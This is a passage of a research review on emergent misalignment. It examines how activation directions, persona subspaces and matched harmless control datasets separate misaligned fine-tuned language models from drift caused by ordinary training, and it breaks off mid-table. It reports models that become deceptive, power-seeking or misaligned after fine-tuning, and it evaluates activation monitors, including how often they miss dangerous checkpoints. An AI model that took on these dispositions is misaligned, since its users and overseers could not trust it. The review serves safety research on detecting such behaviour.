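Nadaf's method keeps differences between answers out of the direction. The model first writes an answer under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as cautious. The answer is identical token for token, so its length, tone and topic cancel, leaving the effect of the prompt's description of the writer.

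Nadaf applied this to medicine, finance, sports and code, with 12 differently worded pairs of descriptions in each domain. Each domain gave a persona subspace, the set of all combinations of four directions that capture most of the contrast. Nadaf also built style subspaces from contrasts such as formal and casual writing, and topic subspaces from descriptions of different subjects. For each type of subspace, Nadaf combined the four domains into a shared set of eight directions.

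The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Comparison | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in different domains | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style in different domains | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Topic in different domains | 0.455 | 0.0008 |
| Shared persona and shared style | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
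| Shared persona and shared topic | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

Style's overlap of 0.801 with itself shows only how little a style contrast changes with the subject. Formal writing differs from casual writing in much the same way in medicine and in code, whereas reckless medical advice and reckless programming have less in common. The figure is not evidence that the structure common to all domains is style, because it could be the same whether the persona subspace lay entirely inside the style subspace or at right angles to it.

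The direct comparison between persona and style gives an average overlap of 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance for treating the two as distinct. However, the overlap adds up to about 1.46 over the eight directions, and Nadaf found appreciable overlap in only one or two of them. The persona subspace may therefore contain one or two largely stylistic directions, while the rest have little to do with style. A researcher who reduced the subspace to a single direction could end up with a stylistic one.

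Even with this method, the two descriptions use different words and can differ in length, although Nadaf matched the lengths of the key phrases. Reading an answer as the work of a reckless writer is also different from giving reckless advice.

Nadaf therefore tested whether the subspace affects behaviour. Removing a version of it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. This is good evidence that the subspace matters for misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to take on any character. All these measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and Nadaf notes that other persona or style prompts could draw the boundary elsewhere.

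### Do models trained on different topics give the same direction?

Soligo and colleagues found similar trait directions in models trained on different topics, which suggests that the directions don't mainly reflect the topic of the training data. Nadaf reports that the cosines between these models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others, trained on different data, eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. All the models started from the same chat assistant, so the agreement might not extend to other starting points.

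Haseeb and Tahir found similar agreement in the attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention. They ranked the heads in their medical, financial and sports models by how far each moved activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When they replaced the output of the finance model's top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, the rate was 55.3%. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%.

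High agreement could be an artefact of the method, for instance if misaligned answers were always shorter or the grader always disliked the same tone. Bakman and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to keep research data so that others can reproduce a study. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, such as keeping app users' private data. The researchers repeated this for gender equality and physical safety. The directions they built for each domain, using Soligo and colleagues' method, were nearly perpendicular.

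This does not contradict Soligo and colleagues, because the two studies examined different kinds of misalignment. Bakman and colleagues' training data were harmless in context, and their models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of general questions. Their result shows that subtracting activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones doesn't always produce the same direction. The control is imperfect, because each model gave misaligned answers mainly in its own domain. Those answers therefore came from different sets of questions, which could have made the directions less alike.

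Agreement across topics also cannot rule out a confound that all the topics share. Medical, financial and sports advice all have a user asking for advice and an assistant answering in prose. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, varied the format as well. They rewrote harmful medical answers, and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, as code with the same content, then compared the fine-tuned models' directions.

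| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | +0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | +0.18 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | +0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same content as code | Qwen | +0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

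In the Qwen results, the direction depended more on the format of the training data than on its subject. Changing the subject from medicine to aesthetic taste gave a cosine of 0.80, while changing only the format of the medical data gave 0.46. The ranges of the two cosines across layers did not overlap.

Li and colleagues found a misalignment direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. They conclude that no single misalignment direction applies to every training set.

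Another explanation is that the models share a disposition but the method mixes it with different formats. For models trained on code, the direction may partly represent the contrast between prose and code because of how the grader treats answers in code. Rewriting the data in another format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, so there would be fewer misaligned answers to average and the directions would be noisier. Noise alone would bring the cosines closer to zero, but it would be unlikely to make removing the direction more than triple the rate of misaligned answers.

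Nadaf's results give some support to a shared disposition. With identical answers, the persona subspaces for medicine and code overlapped by 0.479, not far below the highest overlap between any two domains, 0.545 for finance and sports. However, Nadaf measured how an untuned model represents a description of the writer, whereas Li and colleagues measured the behaviour of fine-tuned models. A more direct test would be to have Li and colleagues' models read the same pairs of misaligned and aligned prose answers, and to build each model's direction from those pairs. If the cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions remained near zero, the format of the models' own answers could not be the reason.

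## How much of the shift also appears after harmless fine-tuning?

Even when a trait direction contains no format or wording, the shift along it can include general drift from fine-tuning that has nothing to do with harmful data. Researchers can estimate this drift by measuring how far a model trained on harmless data moves along the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt did this with secure code, and Nghiem and colleagues did it with maths problems and cautious sports stories. In both studies, some models trained on harmless data moved a long way, and along one direction such a model moved slightly further than its counterpart trained on harmful data.

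### Drift back towards the pretrained model

There are two competing accounts of how fine-tuning on insecure code changes a chat assistant. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that it erodes the training that made the assistant well behaved, so the pretrained model's habits return. The other account is that it amplifies a particular misaligned persona that the model can already represent. Part of the evidence for erosion is a comparison of the probabilities that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave to an answer in which the speaker wishes to kill dangerous humans. The pretrained model and the insecure-code model gave it similarly high probabilities, and the chat assistant gave it a much lower one. This comparison cannot show which account is right, because a model fine-tuned on secure code might have moved just as far back toward the pretrained model.

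Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with two directions in the later layers. The alignment direction runs from the pretrained model's activations to the chat assistant's, so a fine-tuned assistant with a negative cosine has moved back towards the pretrained model. The persona direction runs from aligned answers to misaligned ones. These are the results for four fine-tunes of the chat assistant, from one training run each:

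| Fine-tuning | Movement along alignment direction | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, adapter | −58.8 | +0.112 |
| Secure code, adapter | −62.2 | +0.001 |
| Insecure code, all weights | −123.1 | −0.104 |
| Secure code, all weights | −117.2 | −0.052 |

All four models had cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80 with the alignment direction. Fine-tuning on secure code moved the assistant back towards the pretrained model, as insecure code did, and moved it slightly further than insecure code when both used an adapter. Only the model trained on insecure code with an adapter moved towards the persona.

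The squared cosines give each direction's share of the activation difference's squared length. For the insecure-code adapter, these shares are about 56% (0.75²) and 1.3% (0.112²). The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the shares hardly overlap, and roughly 42% of the squared length lies along neither. Without a secure-code comparison, someone inspecting this difference would mostly be looking at something that harmless code also produces.

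Erosion does not easily explain two of the results. Full fine-tuning moved the assistant back as far as anything else did, yet almost none of its answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned the pretrained model itself, which has no chat training to lose. After they trained it on insecure code with an adapter, 1.8% of its answers were misaligned, 1.4 percentage points more than with secure code. The shift had a cosine of +0.15 with the persona direction, which therefore accounted for about 2% of the shift's squared length. The model also moved slightly towards the chat assistant (+0.24), the opposite direction from erosion.

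The comparison slightly favours the insecure-code adapters, because the researchers built the persona direction from those models. Directions from separate training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, so the direction does not capture only the peculiarities of one model. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, which rarely gave misaligned answers.

General drift can also be measured in the weights. Drake and Eberstadt compared how strongly each weight update projected onto the persona direction with a random baseline of matched size. For the chat assistant, the insecure-code adapter scored 3.7 times the baseline and the secure-code adapter 1.7 times. Full fine-tuning scored 1.3 to 1.5 times the baseline with either kind of code. A researcher who had only the random baseline would attribute the whole 3.7 to insecure code, even though the adapter trained on harmless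 code reached almost half that score.

### Why raw movement and cosines can disagree

In the table above, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the assistant about twice as far along the alignment direction as the adapter did. This doesn't show that it eroded twice as much of the model's alignment because, as with the raw persona projections, total distance explains most of the gap. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about twice as far overall (roughly 154 against 78), and the cosines of −0.80 and −0.75 show that the two shifts had a similar makeup.

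Cosines can also mislead in the other direction, because the same movement along the trait gives a smaller cosine when unrelated drift grows. The two insecure-code adapters moved by similar amounts along the persona direction, 8.1 units for the pretrained model and 8.8 for the chat assistant. The pretrained model's cosine was still about a third higher (0.148 against 0.112), because the assistant also drifted a long way back along the alignment direction. Over five training runs, the raw movements averaged 8.6 and 7.9, but they varied enough between runs that neither model clearly moved further. Reporting the raw projection, the cosine and the total length together avoids both mistakes.

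Comparisons also need repeated training runs. Over four runs of full fine-tuning, the persona cosine averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, a gap of −0.008 with a spread of 0.032. The movement away from the persona came from full fine-tuning and not from the insecure code. The first run alone gave −0.10 for insecure code and −0.05 for secure code, which could have suggested that a model with enough capacity learns insecure code by actively moving away from the persona. The gap between the adapters did hold up over five runs. Secure-code adapters moved by only 0.2 to 0.4 units on average, compared with about 8 for insecure code.

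### Did the plain-text template add to the drift?

Drake and Eberstadt trained every model on a plain-text template without chat markers, so that the pretrained model and the chat assistant would receive identical inputs. But plain text is an unusual format for a chat assistant and more typical for a pretrained model. Learning to answer in it could push the assistant's activations back towards the pretrained model, whatever the answers contain. If so, part of the common drift reflects format, and calling the drift a loss of alignment would be an overstatement.

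It is an inference that the template is the main cause of the common drift. The researchers checked that misaligned behaviour also appears in the chat format, but that check did not measure the drift. Training the assistant on secure code in its usual chat format would settle the question. If the cosine with the alignment direction stayed near −0.75, the template could not be the main cause.

The arithmetic may also contribute something. The chat assistant's activation enters both vectors, with opposite signs:

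δ = h_ft − h_chat, and the alignment direction points along h_chat − h_pre

If the activation vectors of the pretrained model, the assistant and the fine-tuned model had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the cosine between the change from pretrained model to assistant and the change from assistant to fine-tuned model would be exactly −0.5. That figure does not apply to real models, because a fine-tuned model is closely related to the assistant it came from. But the example shows that a negative cosine can appear even when the vectors are unrelated, so it is weak evidence of a return to the pretrained model's values. The comparison between secure and insecure code is much less affected by this problem, because both models start from the same assistant and any such bias should affect both.

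### A pull towards misalignment in the first training step

General drift can also point towards misalignment from the first weight update. Nadaf measured how much more probability a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model assigns to misaligned answers than to aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. Nadaf then computed the cosine between the direction in weight space that increases this preference fastest and the first weight update from several kinds of training data.

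| Source of the first update | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

All the cosines are small, but those from real text are thousands of times larger than chance, and harmless chat scores higher than insecure code. A positive cosine therefore shows very little about the content of the data. The effect of intent appeared only when Nadaf compared insecure code with the educational version, which contains the same code. In that comparison, insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers on 69% of 75 prompt groups, and the average difference was about 7% of what the two datasets had in common. Nadaf does not establish what this common part is. These measurements are of weight updates, not activations, but a researcher who skipped the paired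 comparison would make the same mistake with either.

### When harmless data change behaviour

General drift from harmless fine-tuning may affect behaviour, so subtracting it may not be safe. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary maths or programming problems and tested them on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and power-seeking. Scores changed by about 5 percentage points on average, with individual changes from −26 to +18. Improvements and declines were about equally common.

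Elcock and colleagues also looked at activations. For each of seven traits they measured the distance between the two averages that define a trait direction (text with the trait and text without it), and compared it before and after fine-tuning:

separation ratio = distance after fine-tuning / distance before fine-tuning

A ratio below 1 means the model's activations distinguish less sharply between the two kinds of text. Maths and code training lowered the ratio for refusal and power-seeking but left it fairly stable for stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems. Across models and checkpoints, changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour (absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95).

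These results complicate the use of a harmless twin as a baseline. If maths training makes a model refuse less, part of the general drift is a real change in the trait, and subtracting that drift removes a change a safety researcher may care about. The remainder is the additional effect of the harmful content, which can be smaller than the total change in the model's disposition. The trait direction used to measure the shift may also differ in length between the original and fine-tuned models, even when the fine-tuning data contains only maths.

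Drift depends on the training method as well as the data, so a harmless comparison model has to be trained the same way as the misaligned one. Elcock and colleagues trained the same models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The models improved at the tasks, but their alignment scores moved by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions also reduced drift in ordinary fine-tuning. On two of the models, the strongest penalty reduced it from 4.7 to 2.3 points.

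Some harmless fine-tuning runs produce no measurable change in character. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it for the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After small and medium amounts of training, most shifts in these traits were too small to distinguish from no change.

### Maths and bad medical advice can look alike

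Nghiem and colleagues tracked general drift throughout training in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained adapters on 1,000 examples from each dataset and took 13 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they projected the average activation difference onto seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They divided each projection by the length of the original model's average activation to make the results comparable between models.

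One axis in this seven-dimensional space accounted for 78.6% of the variance between runs. Movement along it meant mainly less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, but it was not specific to misalignment training. In Llama and Gemma, models trained on GSM8K moved along it in the same direction as models trained on bad medical advice, with cosines of about 0.98 for both, and differed only in how far they moved. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless runs also moved in a somewhat different direction.

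Harmless runs helped define the axis, which could have made the agreement circular, but leaving out the maths runs hardly changed the axis (cosine 0.999). A more important limit is that projecting onto seven traits discards all other information in the activations. For example, a model trained on maths and one trained on medical advice presumably differ in topic, which the seven trait scores would hardly show. Harmless and harmful training look alike on a measure designed for alignment, which is the measure a researcher would want to use, but their full activation differences may not be the same.

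Fine-tuning on maths was not always harmless either. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers are misaligned, and nine of Mistral's 39 maths checkpoints exceeded that threshold. A researcher who labels runs by their training data, without testing behaviour, would count those nine as safe.

### Which rulers separate harmful from harmless training?

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a predictor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the activation measurements. They used insecure code, bad medical advice, maths and a mixture containing some harmful requests to fit it, then applied it to 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three other datasets. The predictor was either linear or a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn thresholds and interactions.

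| Measurement | Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| "Evil" persona direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the activation difference | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

With a linear predictor, the persona direction missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones, as one would expect if it also responds to general drift. Nghiem and colleagues compare this result with that of a random forest using the seven traits, which makes the difference look larger than it is. When both used a linear predictor, the seven traits missed more dangerous checkpoints than the persona direction and flagged nearly as many safe ones. The advantage of the seven traits depends on a predictor that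 can use their combinations.

To check whether any seven directions would work, the researchers repeated the test with directions for verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. A random forest using these directions missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9%. The alignment traits carry information that style does not. Random directions still caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints. They are unlikely to represent misalignment in particular, so they probably measured how far each model had moved.

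That shortcut was available because the harmless part of the test was fairly easy. Twelve of the 36 runs used number sequences with bad associations, which did not make these models misaligned and barely changed their activations. These runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, and the other 95 came from harmful runs that had not crossed the 6% threshold. A harder test needs harmless training that changes the model's activations a lot.

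### Reckless and cautious sports stories

Nghiem and colleagues built such a test from a dataset about extreme sports, whose answers are first-person stories endorsing reckless behaviour. For every prompt, GPT-4o wrote a second story with a safety-conscious narrator. They drew three sets of 1,000 prompts and, for each set, trained one copy of each model on the reckless stories and another on the cautious ones. With four models, this gave 24 runs. The two runs in each pair used the same prompts, sampling order and training recipe. None of the predictors had been fitted on this dataset.

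| Model | Harmless drift as a share of harmful drift | Misaligned answers, reckless stories | Misaligned answers, cautious stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 7.4% | 0.46% |
| Mistral 7B | about 36% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 31% | 21.7% | 0% |

The drift is the length of the seven-trait vector at the end of training, and the last two shares are estimates from the midpoints of the reported intervals. In every model, both kinds of story moved activations along the main axis. The cautious Llama model drifted nearly three quarters as far as the reckless one but gave no misaligned answers, so the length of the drift doesn't measure misalignment. The 0.46% for Qwen is a single answer. Each percentage comes from at most 216 answers, so a true rate of about 1% would be easy to miss, but the gap between the two conditions is far too large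 to be chance.

A share of 72% does not mean that subtracting the harmless drift would leave 28%. That holds only if the two shifts point in exactly the same direction. If their cosine were 0.9, the remainder would be 47% as long as the harmful drift:

√(1 + 0.72² − 2 × 0.72 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

Researchers therefore have to subtract the vectors themselves, because the lengths alone do not determine what is left.

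The random forest performed well on this test. It missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. For the fully trained Llama models, it predicted 16.3% misaligned answers after the reckless stories and 3.4% after the cautious ones. The six missed checkpoints had true misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, just over the threshold. Four of them were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. The linear predictor did much worse and flagged all 45 of Mistral's safe checkpoints.

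This is the best evidence so far that activation measurements can detect harmful content on top of general drift, since the prompts and the fine-tuning recipe were the same. The stories could still differ in tone or length as well as in caution, depending on how one builds the harmless dataset.

### What direction, magnitude and profile can each show

A shift in activations along a given axis is informative only if harmless fine-tuning doesn't move the model along that axis too. Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction met this condition for adapters, since training on secure code hardly moved the model along it. The main axis in Nghiem and colleagues' study did not meet it for Llama or Gemma. This may be because the two studies measured different things, though that is an inference. Nghiem and colleagues' axis, along which helpfulness and harmlessness decline, may mostly track the loss of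 a chat assistant's usual behaviour. That would make it more like Drake and Eberstadt's alignment direction than their persona direction. Projecting the activation difference between a pretrained model and its chat version onto the seven traits would test this.

The magnitude of the shift measures how much a model has changed, but not what changed. It ranks runs reasonably well when the model, method and amount of training are the same. In Nghiem and colleagues' study, two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis (both about 0.49), but the run trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the run trained on subtly wrong professional advice gave 29.2%. The 4.0% figure excludes answers in code, so it may be somewhat low, but that exclusion is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

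With longer training, the magnitude of the shift is no longer a reliable sign of misalignment. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, misalignment stayed below 6% throughout. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis still flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. An alarm that also accounted for the number of steps flagged none in three of the models and 2.8% in Gemma. In full fine-tuning, movement along the main axis levelled off within 10 steps, so distance no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed after that point.

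The profile, meaning the pattern across all seven traits, separated harmful from harmless runs best, and it distinguished the two Llama runs that had moved equally far. But researchers cannot read it as seven separate findings about the model's character, because the traits that mattered most for prediction differed from model to model, and the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the traits as a joint coordinate system. A matching profile is evidence that a model has changed in the same way as earlier misaligned versions of it, but not that it has become, say, more power-seeking.

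Even that limited claim holds only under conditions close to those used to fit the predictor. Rewording the prompts that define the traits raised the share of checkpoints the alarm missed from 1.8% to 8.8%, and moving from adapters to full fine-tuning raised it to about 22%. The alarm flagged no checkpoints from models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning. A version that used a linear classifier on seven traits and the number of steps flagged 95% of the harmless Alpaca checkpoints in Llama.

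The predictor also needs examples of misalignment to learn from. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted it without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data, the remaining data had three dangerous checkpoints for Llama, none for Qwen or Gemma, and 65 for Mistral. The refitted predictor missed every dangerous advice checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and 1.9% of those in Mistral.

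## What does a matched harmless dataset cancel, and what does it leave?

Subtracting the activation difference of a model fine-tuned on the matched harmless dataset should remove whatever the two training runs have in common, which ought to include most of the effect of topic and the general drift from fine-tuning. Any other difference between the harmless and harmful answers, such as tone, stays in the result along with the misaligned disposition.

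### The subtraction and its assumptions

Suppose the original model, the misaligned model and the twin all read the same text. Then

δ_misaligned − δ_twin = (h_misaligned − h_base) − (h_twin − h_base) = h_misaligned − h_twin

The original model cancels out, so comparing the two fine-tuned models directly gives the same answer. Researchers still need the original model to interpret that answer, because a gap of 1 along a trait direction could mean that the misaligned model moved towards the trait or that training on the good answers moved the twin away from it.

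If the activation difference is a sum of parts, the subtraction acts on each part separately, and each cancels under a different condition. Topic cancels if the prompts are the same, format and style cancel only if the two sets of answers look and sound alike, and general drift cancels if the recipe and amount of training are the same. Using the same random seed removes one source of noise by giving both models the same starting adapter weights and order of examples. However, a result from one seed may not hold for another.

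The subtraction also assumes that the effects of subject and harmfulness are additive. Training on harmful medical advice might produce something that neither medicine nor harmfulness would produce alone, such as a representation of quack doctors. This representation would stay in the remainder and look like part of a general disposition. Repeating the subtraction with a second subject is a partial check, since a general disposition should appear in both remainders.

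In the invented example with axes for topic, format and trait, a perfect twin gives

(8, 4, 1) − (8, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

The flawed ruler u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which read 3.2 before the subtraction, now reads 0.8, and all of it is trait. But suppose the harmful answers are also blunter than the good ones, and let the second axis cover style as well as format. Then

(8, 6, 1) − (8, 4, 0) = (0, 2, 1)

and the ruler reads 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, of which 1.2 is style. More than half of the reading is a confound, even though the twin had exactly the same prompts.

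Equal numbers of training steps don't guarantee equal drift either. A chat assistant already answers medical questions roughly as the good examples do, so the twin probably has less to learn than the harmful model. In Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports test, the harmless models drifted about a third to three quarters as far as the harmful ones. If the invented twin reached only (6, 3, 0), the remainder would be (2, 1, 1) and the ruler would read 1.4, of which 0.6 would come from format.

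One remedy is to remove everything along the direction of the twin's shift, whatever the shift's length. Since (6, 3, 0) and (8, 4, 0) point the same way, this would leave (0, 0, 1). But it would also remove any part of the trait that lies along that direction.

### Which harmless data to use

The available controls hold different things constant.

| Control | What it should cancel | What can remain besides the disposition |
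|---|---|---|
| Good answers to the same prompts | Topic and most of the drift | Differences in tone, length and competence |
| Secure code for different requests | Programming in general, code format | Differences between the requests, and the habit of writing vulnerable code |
| The same vulnerable code with an educational purpose | The code itself, including its vulnerabilities | Effects of the reworded requests |

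Wang and colleagues built controls of the first kind. In each of eight subjects, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries, with both correct and incorrect answers. For code, they kept the original programming requests and had GPT-4o write a secure and an insecure solution to each. The increase in the feature for toxic characters separated all the misaligned models in this comparison from the aligned ones. Topic can't explain the separation, because the aligned models had trained on the same queries.

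Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad answers in the same data while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples, which gives a finer test than comparison with a single matched harmless dataset. The toxic-character feature rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health and 75% for code. The subject stayed constant, so something in the bad answers raised the feature. That could include their tone, since a larger share of bad answers also means more sarcasm in the dataset.

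Secure code is the best-known control, but according to Domingues and colleagues, the original secure and insecure datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. Comparing them therefore holds programming constant as a subject, but not the particular tasks. Drake and Eberstadt, like several others, instead describe the secure dataset as safe solutions to the same requests. The mismatch slightly weakens Drake and Eberstadt's comparisons, although a difference in coding tasks seems unlikely to explain why only insecure code moved their adapters towards the persona direction.

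Some popular datasets have no published control. Drake and Eberstadt note that the risky-financial and extreme-sports advice came without harmless versions, while the bad medical advice came with 7,049 matched good answers. Domingues and colleagues collected 41 datasets reported to cause emergent misalignment, and 30 of them include aligned answers to the same prompts.

A control can also fail without anyone noticing. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* computed a direction from the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original on 115 prompts. After training on insecure code, this direction separated the activations of the two small Qwen models 99.6% of the time. After training on secure code, the same procedure scored 50%, which is chance, with an effect size of zero.

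The paper concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data. But an effect of exactly zero is surprising, because Drake and Eberstadt's secure-code models differed substantially from the original. An adapter accidentally switched off during measurement would give the same result. Before relying on a control like this, a researcher should check that the control's training changed the model at all.

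### What the EMERGE controls did

The largest set of controls comes from Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and trained a control for each of the 104 combinations. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding test questions on the same subject as the training data. The score for each behaviour is the increase in its rate as a share of the largest possible increase:

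score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, scores 0.25. Negative scores mean that the model behaved better after fine-tuning.

| Behaviour | Harmful training | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| False factual claims | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
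| Average of all eight | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

Most controls were close to harmless, which supports using them as a baseline. But training on the good answers also made the models less deceptive than they were originally, and this improvement accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 difference in deception. Reporting only that difference would overstate how much more deceptive the harmful training made the models. The same could happen with activations, so studies should also report the twin's shift from the original model.

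The secure-code control for Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. Secure code was also the only control in the main experiments that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues treat this result as a possible confound. Part of the shift after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

The mismatch in prompts makes the shift hard to use. If the two datasets had shared their prompts, it would be reasonable to assume that the insecure-code model underwent the same change and to subtract it, but with different prompts this is less certain. The mismatch cannot have caused the shift, because a control's score doesn't depend on what another dataset contains. Secure code had little effect on the other seven models, and Ministral was the most easily misaligned model in the benchmark and lost the most general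 ability during harmful training. The shift may therefore be due more to Ministral than to secure code.

Matching the prompts did not keep the models equally capable either. On tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions, the harmful models lost 1.36 percentage points on average, while the controls gained 0.14. A model trained to give wrong answers may have become worse at giving right ones, and subtracting the control does not remove that change. Lost ability was probably a small part of the result here, since its correlations with the four behaviours most exposed to this problem never exceeded 0.27 in absolute value.

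These results measure behaviour, so they show whether the controls were free of misalignment but not how well their activation differences would cancel. Domingues and colleagues trained one model per combination, and their paper is inconsistent about whether a harmful model and its control shared a seed.

### The educational version of insecure code

If the control is Betley and colleagues' educational dataset, both models learn to write the same vulnerabilities, so the narrow skill of writing them should also cancel. That skill would remain in the difference if the control were secure code.

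When Nadaf compared the first weight updates from insecure and educational code, finding the small difference between them depended on pairing readings from the same prompt group. Most of the variation in the readings came from the prompts used to test the models, and the two datasets' readings had a correlation of 0.99 across prompt groups. Pairing removed this variation. Within the same prompt group, the insecure reading was higher 69% of the time, compared with only about 54% when one reading was picked at random from each dataset.

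After 375 training steps, the models' answers were somewhat more misaligned after training on educational code, the reversed order mentioned at the start. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. On average, both kinds of training also raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The educational model was therefore not a harmless baseline in this experiment, and subtracting its activations could remove some of the misalignment researchers want to measure.

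The reversed order is weak evidence that educational code is worse. Nadaf's automatic grader gave only about ten distinct scores, so the misalignment rate depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score. Still, the result shows that a control that worked on one model may not work on another, so researchers have to test the control's behaviour each time.

### Good answers can teach a bad habit

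Even a screened dataset of good answers can make a model misaligned. Bakman and colleagues removed every training example that a grader considered misaligned, generally less than 1% of each dataset. They trained some models on advice about selecting breeding animals by sex, which is normal practice, then asked them about fairness between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Other models, trained on advice about research data, gave misaligned answers about users' private data 11.9–31.2% of the time, up from at most 2.4%.

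A general misalignment test would have missed most of this, since the models rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions. Adding general safety data didn't reliably help, even at four times the amount of the original training data. A twin therefore needs testing on questions that resemble its training prompts but call for a different answer. If it fails, subtracting it may cancel part of the trait.

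Bakman and colleagues chose their subjects to produce this effect, so it is probably much weaker in an ordinary set of good medical answers. The risk is greatest when the harmful and harmless datasets both reinforce a behaviour that is acceptable only in some contexts. For example, a model trained to give reckless investment advice and a matched model trained on sensible advice for professional traders might both learn to recommend risky investments to everyone.

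### What remained after subtracting a model from the same domain

Vetter and colleagues applied the subtraction to sparse autoencoder features. Their misaligned and aligned models had trained on medical, legal and security advice, with 5,400 examples per dataset. The misaligned versions gave 17 to 35% misaligned answers, and the aligned ones never more than 0.42%. The researchers ranked the features by

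feature shift = average activation in misaligned model − average activation in aligned model

They expected the effects of each domain to cancel, but most of the features with the largest shifts still concerned prompt structure, conversation format or individual tokens. Features related to alignment were easiest to find in the middle layers. Most changes in early layers were in how the model represented the prompt's structure, while most in later layers were in the structure of its output.

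These features may not have cancelled because the harmful answers differed from the good ones in layout or phrasing. The two training runs may also have drifted apart in ways unrelated to their content. Vetter and colleagues used a single seed for everything, so their results don't show how much two aligned models would differ. If a comparison between two such models produced a similar list of structural features, most of the list would be noise.

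Individual features illustrate the mismatch, noted earlier, between the size of a shift and its effect. These are six of the features that made the aligned models misaligned when the researchers steered with them:

| Model | Feature | Rank in medical, legal and security models | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
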